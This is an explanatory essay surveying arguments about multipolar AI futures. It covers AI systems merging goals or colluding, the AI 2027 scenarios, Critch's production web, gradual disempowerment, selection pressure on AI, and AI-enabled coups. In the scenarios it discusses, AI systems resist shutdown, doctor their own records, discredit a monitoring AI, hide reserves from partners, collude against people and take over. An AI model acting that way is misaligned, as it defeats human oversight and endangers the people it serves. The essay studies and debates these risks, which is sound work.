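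The choice of weights can also leave one system with nothing. Suppose the paperclip system is stronger than the staple system, and they agree on weights of 0.7 and 0.3. If a gram of steel makes either one paperclip or one staple, the successor will make only paperclips, because each paperclip scores 0.7 and each staple 0.3. The staple system will have given up everything and got no staples. One fix is for the successor to draw lots once, with a 70% chance of serving only the paperclip goal and a 30% chance of serving only the staple goal. This works like the ten-sided die, except that the loser has already handed over everything it could have attacked with.

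Dai suggests that if this works, any society of AI systems might voluntarily merge into a singleton. Minds that can't merge but can rewrite themselves might all adopt the same combined goal, with a trusted third party checking that nobody cheats. He notes that this process could stop with two blocs left, because no third party would remain to check them.

### What could stop a merger

Each part of the plan has critics. Hanson raises the most basic doubt, pointing out that many things besides values affect coordination, and that agents with identical values can still coordinate badly. For example, two doctors who both want a patient to live may each assume that the other has given the drug.

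Dai answers that differences in values seem to cause most of the coordination problems people face. Large companies lose money to shirking, office politics and the monitoring these require, and much of that loss would disappear if everyone wanted the same thing. He adds that developers will eventually be able to explore far more kinds of minds than biological evolution did, and that some of these are bound to coordinate much better than people. That may well be true in the long run, but it isn't evidence of how well the first powerful systems will coordinate.

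Present-day systems may also have no utility function to contribute. They are neural networks, large arrays of numbers adjusted by training, and any goals they have may be spread throughout the network. Dai replies that a system would only need to isolate the parts that encode its goals, not write them out as a formula. He also expects systems with separable goals to outcompete the others, because they could merge. But companies choose designs based on what customers will pay for, and that doesn't include separable goals.

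The most practical objection is that AI systems could cheat on their agreements. The police can find a person who breaks an agreement, but software can copy itself to a server on another continent. An AI system could therefore claim to transfer all its property to the successor while keeping a secret reserve, which inspecting the successor's code would not reveal. A system that opens its own code for inspection might also show its partner a harmless version and run another.

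Critics also point out that AI systems would probably get better at coordinating gradually. No current AI can merge with another in Dai's sense, and people might notice partial versions of this ability before a complete one existed, though that would help only if they acted on what they saw.

### Why people could not join on equal terms

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares restated the argument for a wider audience in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Won’t AIs need the rule of law?*, they say it is hard to predict whether there will be several comparable superintelligences. If there are, they expect the systems to inspect each other's minds, redesign themselves so that others can see they are trustworthy, or jointly build a third AI.

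If an AI invited people to help design that third AI, they couldn't propose a trustworthy design of their own or tell an honest proposal from a deceptive one. They would also struggle to supply a utility function, since nobody knows how to write one for a person, let alone for humanity. Each extra party to the deal would also leave less for the others.

Hanson argues that if AI systems robbed people, they would fear being robbed next. This doesn't reassure Yudkowsky and Soares, who reply that nobody considers a farmer a thief for collecting eggs from his hens. In the same way, they argue, two AI systems could scrupulously respect each other's property and never think of applying the same rule to people.

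Dai draws a similar conclusion about Hanson's hope that people could live under whatever law AI systems use among themselves. Systems that keep the peace by merging would have no such law to protect people. He also sees a problem for safe AI, because many researchers want AI systems to be corrigible, meaning that people can shut them down or change how they work. A corrigible system seemingly couldn't merge with one that isn't, because its partner would be giving half the joint enterprise to something people could switch off. If merging is a large advantage, the systems that people can still control will miss out on it.

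The best reply, I think, concerns the owners.

 

OpenAI has full access to the code and numbers behind its Dots, and strong commercial reasons to stop Meta's systems from reading them. As long as companies control their own systems, it is unclear why rival systems would be able to inspect each other when their owners could not inspect them.

People could also use the methods that AI systems use to build trust with each other. If one AI can prove its intentions to another, its owner could demand the same proof. If two systems plot by email, a person could pose as an AI and ask about the plan. A scenario in which AI systems easily trust each other but people cannot check them therefore needs an explanation for the difference. Yudkowsky's explanation is that the systems would be far more intelligent than people, and a human auditor cannot use a proof that only a superintelligence can follow.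 This is plausible for systems far beyond human ability, but much less plausible for the systems that come before them.

### Rivals who talk to each other more often

A simpler version of the argument requires only that strong parties communicate with each other faster and more often than they do with weak ones, not that AI systems can read each other's code or merge their goals. For example, oligarchs who hate each other still manage to exploit a country together.

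Suppose two industrial nations both want a tribe's land. The nations are old enemies, so a member of the tribe offers to help one of them trap the other in return for protection. The offer is good, and the nation considers it. But before it next meets the tribe, it meets its enemy many times to argue about borders and trade, and in one of these arguments it hints at the tribe's offer to win a point. The enemy grows suspicious, which makes the trap less valuable, and then makes a counter-offer that the tribe can't match. Neither nation set out to betray the tribe, but most of the negotiations take place without it, and in the end the two nations divide the land.

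A reader of Dai's post observed that real empires behaved in much this way. European powers fought each other constantly, yet they divided much of Africa and Asia among themselves more or less peacefully. The reader imagines a prophet in a Native American tribe who advises it to register as a nation, sign treaties and rely on the balance of power, in the disastrously mistaken belief that the laws that keep the peace among Europeans will protect the tribe too.

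Siam and Ethiopia were exceptions. Siam stayed independent partly because it was a useful buffer between British and French colonies, though it lost territory to both powers. Ethiopia defeated an Italian army in 1896, using many weapons it had acquired from Europeans. Both states had something to bargain or fight with. Conquered peoples often survived because their conquerors wanted their labour, but AI systems that could do all the work themselves would not have that reason to spare anyone.

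Rivals can deal closely with each other without hurting the people who depend on them. Prosecutors and defence lawyers share a jargon and deal with each other far more often than with any one defendant, yet the courts mostly work. Most lawyers wouldn't want to rob their clients even if they could get away with it, and they would be worse off in a society where lawyers did. So the comparison with empires is strongest if the AI systems don't care about people and don't need them. Loyal AI delegates could also narrow the gap in communication.

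### The deal in AI 2027

*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, turns these ideas into a story. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, is racing a Chinese one, DeepCent. The hidden goals of OpenBrain's system, Agent-4, are to keep doing research, gain influence and avoid being shut down, and it gives people about as much weight as people give insects. The company's overseers see warning signs but vote 6–4 to keep using it.

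Agent-4 then has to design its own replacement, Agent-5, and faces the problem that critics raise about merging. Its drives conflict, and it can't tell which it really endorses. So it postpones the question and builds Agent-5 around the single aim of making the world safe for Agent-4. Two systems might be able to merge on similar terms. Even if they couldn't state their goals, they could agree to protect each other, divide the resources, and work out later what to do with them.

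In the version where the race continues, America and China have built enormous arsenals by 2029, and their AI advisers help them negotiate peace. The two governments believe they have a treaty that a new AI, Consensus-1, will enforce. Knowt's *AI 2027*, a set of study notes on the scenario, mentions tamper-evident chips as part of the deal and describes the real treaty as one between the misaligned AIs. Consensus-1 inherits the aims of both AIs and none of humanity's. In 2030, when land that people use begins to limit the robot economy's growth, Consensus-1 releases biological weapons and kills almost everyone.

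*AI 2027 Response* disputes that the American and Chinese systems would make the deal, because the American one is so much stronger and the two would find it hard to negotiate. A much stronger system might indeed prefer to win outright. The response adds that other large AI companies would probably still matter, which would make the politics more complicated than a contest between two sides.

AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) retells the story with more companies in the race. Agent-4 expects OpenBrain to shut it down, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy. At DeepCent, the copy meets Deep-1, a weaker system that is also misaligned. Agent-4 has better algorithms, while Deep-1 has computing power and its company's trust. So that neither can betray the other, they form something like a "corporate merger", with hundreds of thousands of copies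 of both working throughout DeepCent. Their unequal abilities don't prevent this deal, because the weaker system controls what the stronger one needs.

But an AI also helps people in this version. The American government has Agent-4 and a rival company's system, Elara-3, test each other, using isolated copies to prevent collusion. Elara-3 becomes increasingly confident that Agent-4 is working against people. But Agent-4 has already doctored its own records, and it casts doubt on Elara-3 so skilfully that the scientists can't be certain which system is right. The White House shuts Agent-4 down anyway, but too late to stop its copies abroad.

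A reader's comment on *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* describes a settlement in which Consensus-1 limits Agent-4 to 25% of space resources and Agent-4's Chinese partner to 50%, leaving the rest to human companies and buyers. The same forecasting group thus arrived at two very different deals by changing its assumptions about how many companies were racing and how trustworthy their systems were.

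### Systems with a reason to side with people

Elara-3 illustrates a possibility missing from Yudkowsky's scenario of twenty systems that care nothing for people. If some of the systems are even partly aligned, they may demand that any deal include people, or warn people that the others are plotting. If the twenty systems were to share everything equally, adding humanity as an equal party would reduce each system's share only from 5% to about 4.8%. A system with only a faint concern for people might accept that loss, although one with no concern would have no reason to.

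People could also pay AI systems for help. *Let's compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover* proposes a credible commitment to reward systems that cooperated with people when they could have helped a takeover instead. People would pay after the dangerous period, when they could easily check which systems had cooperated and could afford enormous rewards. But this raises the same problem as Dai's example of the ten-sided die, with people in the position of country A. Once people are safe, they could refuse to pay, and an AI system has to decide beforehand whether to believe them.

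Yudkowsky and Soares think that such offers stop working when people need them most. In *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, also part of the book's supplement, they imagine a few children governing a city of feuding sociopaths. The children have a chest of treasure, which they use to reward anyone who informs on a plot. This works until the sociopaths can take the chest. If people are using misaligned systems to build an aligned superintelligence, its completion will also end those systems' chance of ever taking control, which gives them a strong reason to look for a way to collude before then.

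Time pressure can break up a conspiracy too. While a misaligned system waits for a better moment, a newer and stronger one may overtake it. If it thinks it has a 10% chance of seizing power today and will soon have none, it may rebel early, fail, and alert people to the danger from the other systems. A coalition would have to persuade its weakest and most desperate members to wait, and keep admitting new members as companies released new models.

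### Designing against collusion

Eric Drexler, who has long argued for organising AI as a set of specialised services, thinks developers can arrange their systems so that collusion fails. His *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025) adapts a chapter of his earlier report that lists conditions that help or hinder collusion.

| | Collusion is easier when | Collusion is harder when |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | A few systems have to agree | Many systems have to agree |
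| Defectors | The plan works even if some refuse | A single refusal ruins it |
| Similarity | The systems share a history and aims | They have different histories and opposed aims |
| Communication | Any two can talk freely | Information passes only through limited channels |
| Repetition | They deal with each other repeatedly and see each other's actions | Each decides once and sees little |
| Knowledge | All of them know that these conditions hold | They lack a shared picture of their situation |

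Drexler has in mind systems that answer difficult questions, including questions about AI safety. A developer could have several different models propose answers and several others look for faults, so that one honest critic could expose a deception. Each model would see only what its task required and keep no memory between questions. Yudkowsky's staple-maker would then have to win over every critic without knowing who they were, what they wanted or whether they could ever receive what it promised them.

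Drexler thinks developers already have ordinary reasons to work this way, because competing proposals and varied critics improve the answers, and models that don't change between questions give more stable results. A sympathetic critic doubts that typical software developers would accept the burdens unless many people were worried about collusion. The critic sees a 50% chance that Drexler's ideas would give people enough time to find a more stable solution.

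Yudkowsky has granted that some relatively weak AI systems might fail to cooperate with each other. He asks how people could use those systems to stop stronger ones from destroying the world six months later. Drexler would use them to look for weaknesses in people's defences and ways to repair them, so that the world would be harder to attack by the time stronger systems arrived. They therefore disagree partly about how much useful work people can get from AI systems before the systems can verify each other's promises.

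Drexler's method is also easier to apply inside one laboratory than across an economy. If millions of personal agents such as Dots trade with each other, they will deal repeatedly and see whether their partners keep their word. People will want this because it makes the agents better at business. These conditions are in the left-hand column, and no single developer could change them.

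## The view that competition itself pushes people aside

Competition could also cause people to lose control, even if no AI system plots against them. Suppose two construction firms use AI agents to buy materials. One firm has a manager approve each order, which takes a day. The other lets its agent buy immediately, gets cheaper steel and wins the next contract, so the first firm drops its approval step. People now have less say over the building trade, even though neither firm wanted that and both agents did what their owners asked.

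On this view, people would lose control of a multipolar world through millions of such decisions. Keeping the AI systems evenly matched wouldn't help, because close rivalry forces each firm to drop its approvals. Making the systems obedient wouldn't be enough either, because the agents in this example already obey.

### An outcome that does not depend on who acts

The AI researcher Andrew Critch named this idea in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). A robust agent-agnostic process tends to reach the same outcome no matter which actors carry out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up, so the process is robust. Different people lead at different times, so it is also agent-agnostic. To keep one member away from the restaurant, it may be easier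 to change the whole group's mind than to stop that person alone.

Critch thinks such processes last because something corrects any departure from the path. In an economy, competition does this, since firms that produce faster grow and slower ones shrink. Shutting down one reckless company or aligning one AI system may therefore change little, because another will take its place.

The same thing can happen in war. In another of Critch's stories, two countries build AI systems to detect attacks, and each promises to answer an attack with annihilation. In one version, the system retaliates automatically. In the other, officers have public orders to retaliate when it raises the alarm. In both versions, a detector malfunctions and everyone dies. Involving the officers makes no difference because they carry out the same policy as the automatic system.

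Some of these processes are good. Critch mentions high-reliability organisations, whose safety routines keep working even as the staff change.

### The production web

Critch's main story is about a "production web", a network of automated companies that gradually stops needing people.

1. Software companies sell "management assistants" that study a firm's cash flows and messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can direct their staff without them.
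2. Firms that keep human decision-makers fall behind, so nearly every industry automates its management. Some firms even replace the chief executive.
3. Automated firms in materials, construction, utilities and manufacturing trade more and more with each other, because they negotiate faster than people do. Together they can build almost anything without outside help. Within a few years they replace nearly all their workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.
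4. Human-run banks are too slow for these firms, so they switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose the paper trail. Board members can't tell whether their own companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. The courts are little help, because competition law looks for harm to consumers, and consumers are enjoying very low prices.
5. People finally agree that the companies are pursuing the wrong objectives. By then the factories are well defended and supply people's basic needs, so nobody can stop them. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen run out, and humanity dies.

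Critch then changes who does what, but the ending stays the same. In one variant, software replaces engineers before it replaces managers. In another, some banks adapt by automating and keep the firms as customers, while regulators demand detailed reports on what the firms spend and how this benefits society. But some countries loosen their rules to attract the firms, and their economies boom. Stricter countries have to follow or lose importance. When some people ask for a shutdown, governments find that they would have to fight both the companies and everyone who depends on them.

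A faster version takes little more than a year. Automated organisations earn digital currency by arranging deals between companies. One of them starts building free houses, 10,000 a day at first and later 100,000. Many homeowners, who might object to falling house prices, receive free cars and sometimes yachts. Nearly everyone is delighted, so governments are slower to act than they would be against a pandemic.

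These stories assume that firms always adopt the most efficient method. A reader pointed out that large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and that customers may object to automation. Such delays would give governments more time to agree on limits. But they wouldn't solve the problem in the variant where better regulators notice what is happening and their countries still lose ground to those with looser rules.

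### Why institutions have served people so far

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, explain how people could lose influence over institutions while still voting, shopping and owning property. They argue that economies, cultures and states have roughly served people partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions have needed people's work, taxes, military service and consent. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

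AI could make human participation less necessary, to the point of removing the need for it, and this could also weaken the controls people use deliberately, such as strikes. A strike achieves little if software can do the strikers' jobs. The table sets out the argument for each area.

| | What it has needed from people | What AI could replace | Milder outcome | Worse outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
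| Economy | Workers, and customers with wages to spend | Labour, management and investment decisions | People live well but have little say in what the economy produces | AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and materials |
| Culture | Minds to create ideas and pass them on | Artists, teachers, companions and much of the audience | Human culture flourishes in a small niche | Ideas that harm people spread without needing human followers |
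| State | Taxpayers, soldiers, officials and cooperative citizens | Much of the tax base, the security forces and the civil service | Elections continue but decide little | The state manages people as a threat or a nuisance |

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and for over a century about 60% of national output has gone to pay for labour. People mostly produce things for other people. A café serves its customers because they have money, and most of them have money because someone pays for their work. If AI systems do that work, the money won't go to those customers unless governments redistribute it.

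Employers would have reason to switch to AI because they can copy a trained system and use it without paying minimum wage or social security contributions. People may also stop learning skills before AI can replace them. A student who expects software to take over translation has little reason to spend four years learning it, and a company with the same expectation won't train her. This leaves fewer skilled people for the software to compete with when it arrives.

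Even people who keep working may have less influence over the result. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes teams of people and AI systems whose work reflects different values than people would express without AI. Such teams could still outcompete people working without AI if they were faster or more capable.

Kulveit and colleagues point to a limit on how harmful a cultural idea could become, because a movement that ruined its followers would eventually run out of them. That limit disappears if AI systems can create ideas, choose among them and pass them on. An early and mostly harmless case is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and this material entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in models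 from other companies.

States have depended on people in several ways. A government that relies on taxes has reason to educate its workers, while one that relies on oil revenue can neglect them, though how firmly history supports this link is open to dispute. Police and soldiers can also refuse orders, and a population can revolt. Automated security forces would weaken both checks. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) adds that officials may exclude people simply to save time. If software can allocate a budget in seconds, officials may consider a month of public consultation too slow.

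### How losses in one area speed up losses in another

Companies can influence the state as well as be restrained by it, and the same is true of the state and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of tobacco companies, which spent decades using their money to sway both governments and the public. Companies that profit from replacing people with AI would have similar reasons to lobby, and more money to do it with.

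Trying to fix one area can also weaken another. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and the government taxes AI companies to give everyone an income. People can buy things again, but they now depend on the government's payments, while the government no longer depends on their taxes. If the government also protects them from manipulative AI media, it gains power over what they hear about it. Giving voters more direct control would help only if manipulative media had not already shaped their views.

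The milder outcomes in the table amount to what Bales calls disenfranchisement, and the worse ones include incapacitation. Neither requires an AI system to disobey anyone. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think that aligning individual systems won't be enough, and they say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the slide towards these outcomes. They would begin by measuring it. Governments could track AI's share of national output separately from the shares of labour and capital, how many major corporate decisions AI systems make, and how much money those systems spend without supervision.

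### Which AI systems spread

The AI systems could also become less obedient as they compete. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argues that natural selection would shape them much as it shapes animals. It needs only three conditions, which he takes from the biologist Richard Lewontin:

- Variation: the systems differ, for example because a bank and an army want different things from them.
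- Retention: new systems resemble earlier ones, because developers copy them, modify them or reuse their training data.
- Differences in success: some kinds of system spread more than others.

None of this requires biology or even reproduction. Web browsers evolved in a similar way. Chrome spread as Internet Explorer declined, and Microsoft eventually built a new browser on the technology behind Chrome.

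Useful AI systems would spread, but so would systems that only appear useful. The same danger arises when developers train models to win over an audience. A system built into a company's daily work is harder to switch off, so it is more likely to survive. Systems that gather money and influence can achieve more for their owners. Hendrycks also expects an AI with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" to outperform one that never breaks the law, because the first has more options. He calls such systems selfish, meaning that they behave in ways that help them spread at others' expense, whether or not they intend to.

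The Price equation, a standard formula in evolutionary theory, shows how fast this could happen. If copies keep the traits of their originals, the average level of a trait changes in each round by

Cov(*w*, *z*) ÷ *w̄*

where *z* is how much of the trait a system has, *w* is the number of copies it leaves and *w̄* is the average number of copies. The covariance, Cov(*w*, *z*), is positive if systems with more of the trait tend to leave more copies.

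For example, suppose 1% of AI purchasing agents will break the law when they expect to escape detection, and that this earns them 5% more copies per round than honest agents. In the first round, their share rises by only about 0.05 percentage points. After 95 rounds, they are the majority. This would take almost a century if companies replaced their agents once a year, but less than two years if they did so every week.

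Now suppose inspectors find and delete 10% of the cheating agents in each round. A cheating agent then leaves 1.05 × 0.9 = 0.945 copies for every copy an honest one leaves, and cheating gradually dies out. The three conditions still hold, so we can't predict from them alone which traits will spread.

Hendrycks thinks the record so far is discouraging. Engineers could inspect the rules behind Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997. They understand far less about how later systems work, but chose those systems because they perform better. This is good evidence that developers will give up transparency for performance, but weaker evidence that they will choose systems that act against the developers themselves.

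### When selection would favour systems that serve people

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply to Hendrycks that AI development is closer to domestication than to evolution in the wild. Farmers decide which animals breed and can select for docility. Developers and customers similarly decide which AI systems to copy, and most of them want obedient ones. Engineers can also foresee some effects of a change and redesign a system from scratch, which natural evolution cannot do.

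Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about one case. If AI systems "go feral", reproducing without human supervision, the most aggressive could spread and people would be in grave danger.

But domestication protects people only from traits that the breeder can see and has a reason to remove. A customer may be happy with an agent that obeys her and cheats her competitors, unless the law holds her liable for the cheating. Domestication also doesn't resolve the concern raised by Critch and by Kulveit and colleagues, because even perfectly docile systems could take over the work that gives people influence.

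*Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* (December 2025) gives a different reason for hope. Millidge doubts that fierce competition destroys everything except the drive to multiply. Plankton compete intensely in a fairly uniform ocean, yet no single species has replaced the rest. When one species becomes common, others gain by specialising against it. Millidge thinks human kindness, friendship and anger at cheats came from competition, because groups that cooperated beat individuals who didn't.

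He expects cooperative values to develop among AI systems only if the systems have roughly equal power, something to gain from trade, good communication, ways to punish cheats, long memories of how others behaved, and limits on their ability to calculate. People follow rules such as "don't steal" partly because they can't work out every occasion on which stealing would pay off. An AI system that could work this out might have no use for the rule.

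Commenters on the talk doubted that this cooperation would include people. One observed that corporations have reputations and make agreements with each other, but that a world containing only corporations would be dead. Under Millidge's own conditions for cooperation, people would need enough power to matter in a coalition and something to offer in trade, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to take both away. Millidge hopes that well-aligned AI systems would restrain the others and that brain–computer interfaces will let people communicate fast enough to take part, but he says he has no good answers yet.

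Selection is therefore most likely to favour systems that serve people when people control which systems get copied, can detect bad conduct, and bear the consequences of their choices. A world with rival developers could meet all three conditions, but people would lose control over which systems get copied once AI systems chose and trained their own successors.

### Would a firm loyal to its shareholders take part?

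Christiano, who developed the strategy-stealing argument, doubts that obedient systems could produce anything like the production web. In the discussion of Critch's post, he asks at what point in the story a firm aligned with its shareholders would use its resources against them. Such a firm would also automate and trade at high speed, but its shareholders want profits so that they can buy things, and they need oxygen to live. If oxygen ran short, a loyal AI chief executive would work as hard to secure it as to build factories, and would have warned the board long before. Christiano concludes that the firms in the story are misaligned.

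Critch answers that alignment is a matter of degree and that competition can reduce it. In his scenario, the AI chief executive at first meets regularly with the board, which corrects its decisions. These meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to carry on without them. The AI may warn that it will then make more choices the board dislikes, but rival boards have already accepted this. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they fail to reach an agreement, and competition law may discourage them from trying.

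Christiano would still call that AI misaligned, because it keeps the board content while drifting away from what the board wants. He also thinks that looking after people takes so few resources that ruthless competitors would gain little by neglecting them. He estimates that an investor who reinvests 95% of her returns, in an economy where the average is 99%, will have lost about half her share by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold. Simple compounding gives a smaller loss, about 31%.

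The result depends heavily on how much people spend. An investor who reinvests only half her returns would end up with about 1% of her original share. In a very rich economy, food and housing would cost a tiny fraction of people's returns, so they could afford to reinvest nearly everything. Critch accepts that supporting people would be cheap in the long run. He worries about the early years, when small advantages could help a ruthless group spread its methods within one country, and other countries might copy them to keep up.

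Another participant thought that a handful of governments could stop this, because governments regulate companies for much less serious reasons than human extinction, and loyal AI advisers would warn leaders that they were going to die too. Critch still put the chance of a fatal race to the bottom this century at 10% or more, compared with about 3% at most for a takeover by a single power.

Much of this disagreement is about whether rivals can make agreements in time. But even if Christiano is right about shareholders, a firm loyal to them has no obligation to people who own no shares. Obedient firms could keep their owners rich and safe while everyone else lost their jobs and influence.

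### Would people resist?

People in the production web scenario put up surprisingly little resistance. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, similarly criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing economic pressures in detail but leaving out many of the social mechanisms through which people respond to technology. In their account, Jedlička argues, all the feedback loops make matters worse, and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition.

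Jedlička expects people to organise for and against AI, and countries to adopt it at different speeds. Some people may become attached to AI systems, while others may rebel because they feel their freedom is threatened. A sound bank can fail because its customers expect it to and withdraw their money. Similarly, the belief that powerful AI is coming could cause a major conflict before the technology arrives. Jedlička calls this a "social singularity".

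This is a good reason to doubt that people would lose power smoothly, but a weaker reason to expect them to keep it, because upheaval could also leave them worse off. Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, but they expect AI-equipped security forces to predict unrest and stop it before it threatens the government. If both are right, opposition has its best chance early, while governments still need human workers and soldiers. Opposition would also have to succeed in several countries, or firms could move to those where it failed.

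More exact models might show how much resistance would be enough. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models the central loop in Kulveit and colleagues' argument, using the case of one person who takes advice from an AI system. A whole society would be harder to model, since people can share what they notice and act together.

### Who would hold the power people lost?

Some critics accept that people could lose power gradually but expect someone else to gain it. One reviewer of Critch's post thought the biggest dangers come from AI systems with aims of their own and that stories without a villain distract from them. Hendrycks's argument partly supports this view, since it starts with undirected competition but ends with systems that deceive people and seek power.

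Other critics expect the winners to be a small group of people who own the AI systems. Kulveit and colleagues take that possibility seriously, but they think much of the power could pass to the systems themselves, because AI work would be too fast and complex for anyone to oversee.

Critch regards a story about actors and a story about competition as two descriptions of the same events, just as chemistry and biology both describe the human body. The two descriptions suggest different remedies, and he would use both. Developers could build AI systems that strongly prefer not to push people aside, and governments could reduce the pressure to compete.

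Once the automated firms in the production web trade mainly with each other, one test of who holds power is who could halt the web. If the firms would obey an order to stop from their largest shareholders, those shareholders hold power, and everyone else may live under human domination. If the firms would find ways to carry on despite the order, the AI systems hold power. If each owner can stop one firm but no one can stop them all, nobody holds power.

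## The view that the owners of AI systems are the political actors

Some writers expect that AI systems will remain tools and delegates however capable they become, and that the contest for trust and resources will be among the companies, governments and people who direct them. For example, if the automated firms in Critch's story would stop when their largest shareholders told them to, those shareholders hold the power.

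If the owners of AI systems are the political actors, the number of AI systems in a society doesn't show how power is divided. A country with ten thousand AI systems and two owners would have two political actors. Some people find this view comforting because humanity has long experience of restraining companies and states. Others worry that AI would give would-be dictators the perfect loyalty they have always lacked.

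### AI as normal technology

The comforting version of this view comes mainly from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without becoming actors in it. They describe AI as a tool that people can and should control, and reject the notion of it "as an agent in determining its future".

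In a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan explained why he expects AI's effects to take decades. Developers improve a model, someone builds a product around it, early users learn to work with it, and finally organisations and laws change to suit it. The last step takes longest. For example, when factory owners first got electricity, they tried replacing their steam boilers with electric generators, which didn't work. It took 40 years to learn to rearrange whole factories around the assembly line, with new training and new labour laws.

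People make choices at each of these steps, so they have many chances to refuse or set conditions. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, add that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system. A system that redesigned itself overnight would still have to wait for clinical trials, which often take 10 to 15 years.

Owners also have a selfish reason to keep people in charge. If an agent completes the same 70% of its tasks every time, a company can leave those tasks to it, but if the agent might fail unpredictably on any task, somebody has to watch it. When Narayanan's team tested models released over about two years, accuracy had risen dramatically, but reliability had risen by only five or ten percentage points. He compares a professional using AI to a crane operator, who leaves the lifting to the machine but stays in control of it.

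AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027, expects faster adoption than Narayanan and Kapoor do. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that the boldest users set the pace, while Narayanan and Kapoor look mainly at cautious ones such as hospitals. It cites a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week, and $800 million in US Defense Department contracts with four AI companies. But an army would still have a commander whether it adopted AI in one year or thirty, so faster adoption affects how long people have to object more than it affects who is in charge.

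A bigger weakness is that the view is, as Narayanan and Kapoor say themselves, as much a prescription as a prediction. In his keynote, Narayanan says that a future in which AI systems own and run companies would already be dystopian, whether or not the systems were aligned, because it would harm human dignity and democratic government. He wants policy to prevent it and expects a hard political fight. But Critch's company boards gave up control because their rivals already had. People may be able to keep AI systems as delegates and still decide that the competitive disadvantage is too great.

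### When nobody can refuse an order

*AI-enabled coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a small group could use AI to seize power. Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration* (2025), a profile for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, covers the wider danger of power becoming concentrated in a few hands. In both, AI systems can cause a catastrophe by doing exactly what someone tells them.

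Rulers have long depended on people who could refuse their orders. A president who wants to cancel an election needs soldiers to hold the streets, officials to issue the orders and engineers to keep the power on. In August 1991, coup leaders in Moscow wanted the Alpha special-forces unit to storm the Russian parliament building. Its officers balked, and the coup collapsed within days.

Any large project has had a similar check. Hadshar notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million. Leaders have to convince that many people that the work is good, or at least acceptable, which they wouldn't have to do with an AI workforce.

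Suppose a plot needs 100 people, and each has a 10% chance of refusing or alerting someone. The chance that all 100 go along is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. If AI systems can do the work of 97 of them, the chance that the other three go along is 0.9³, or 73%. Real soldiers don't decide independently, since they watch what other units do. Hadshar mentions coups in which a few battalions won by persuading other forces not to intervene, but the plotters still needed those battalions to take part.

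Hadshar describes several ways to gain command of enough military AI for a coup:

- Open loyalty: developers train the systems to obey a head of state or an official instead of the law.
- Secret loyalty: someone builds systems that appear to behave normally but serve a hidden master, as a spy would. Later generations of AI could carry the same loyalty.
- Hacking: a company or country far ahead in cyber offence takes over many systems at once, or disables them.

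Copies of one model would probably all obey an order or all refuse it. This could benefit the public. If developers trained every military system to follow the law, a president who gave an illegal order might face a more complete refusal than any human army has managed. Hadshar lists training AI to follow the law as one remedy, but warns that people in authority might remove such safeguards once they became inconvenient.

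People plotting a coup with AI would have to trust the AI. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that a person attempting such a coup would make it very easy for misaligned systems to seize power themselves, since the plotter couldn't easily use people to control them at the same time. The commenter adds that if the systems did hand over the country as instructed, it would at least suggest that alignment was working. Hadshar thinks fear of betrayal might deter some plotters.

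A small group might not need a coup to take power. A company with a temporary monopoly on the best AI could earn trillions of dollars a year, and a government funded by taxes on that company would have less reason to care about voters. In Qureshi's account of an interview with her, Hadshar doubts that checks and balances that evolved over centuries to work at human speed would still work at AI speed. Even so, any single owner would start far from economic dominance. By Hadshar's figures, no country now earns more than a quarter of world output, and no company earns as much as 1%. Most of today's powerful people would also lose out if one group took everything, so they have good reason to stop it if they notice in time.

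### How many actors is one model?

An owner with a million obedient AI systems is one political actor, just as a general would be if his soldiers could never desert. This is true even if the systems have different names or do different jobs.

A model that serves many customers is harder to classify. Each of OpenAI's Dots takes instructions from its own user, and two users may want opposite things, so there are normally as many delegates as users. But OpenAI controls the models behind the Dots and could change how they all behave. The question of whom a Dot works for comes up only when its user and OpenAI want different things.

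Hadshar's profile includes a fictional example in which an AI company called Apex wants to merge with its rival Paradox. The merger would give the new company 60% of the computing power used to train and run American AI. The president proposes blocking it. Citizens ask their personal AI advisers about the merger, but most of these are cheaper versions of Apex's or Paradox's models, and they argue persuasively that it serves the national interest. Their arguments, along with economic forecasts from other Apex systems, help defeat the president's proposal.

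Those advisers may have been faithful about recipes and tax returns, but they acted as one bloc on the merger. Even a weak bias could matter. If 20 million voters consult a company's model and it changes the mind of one in 200, it has moved 100,000 votes. Voters could protect themselves by asking a rival's model, but not if both companies want the same merger.

### What AI companies did in 2025 and 2026

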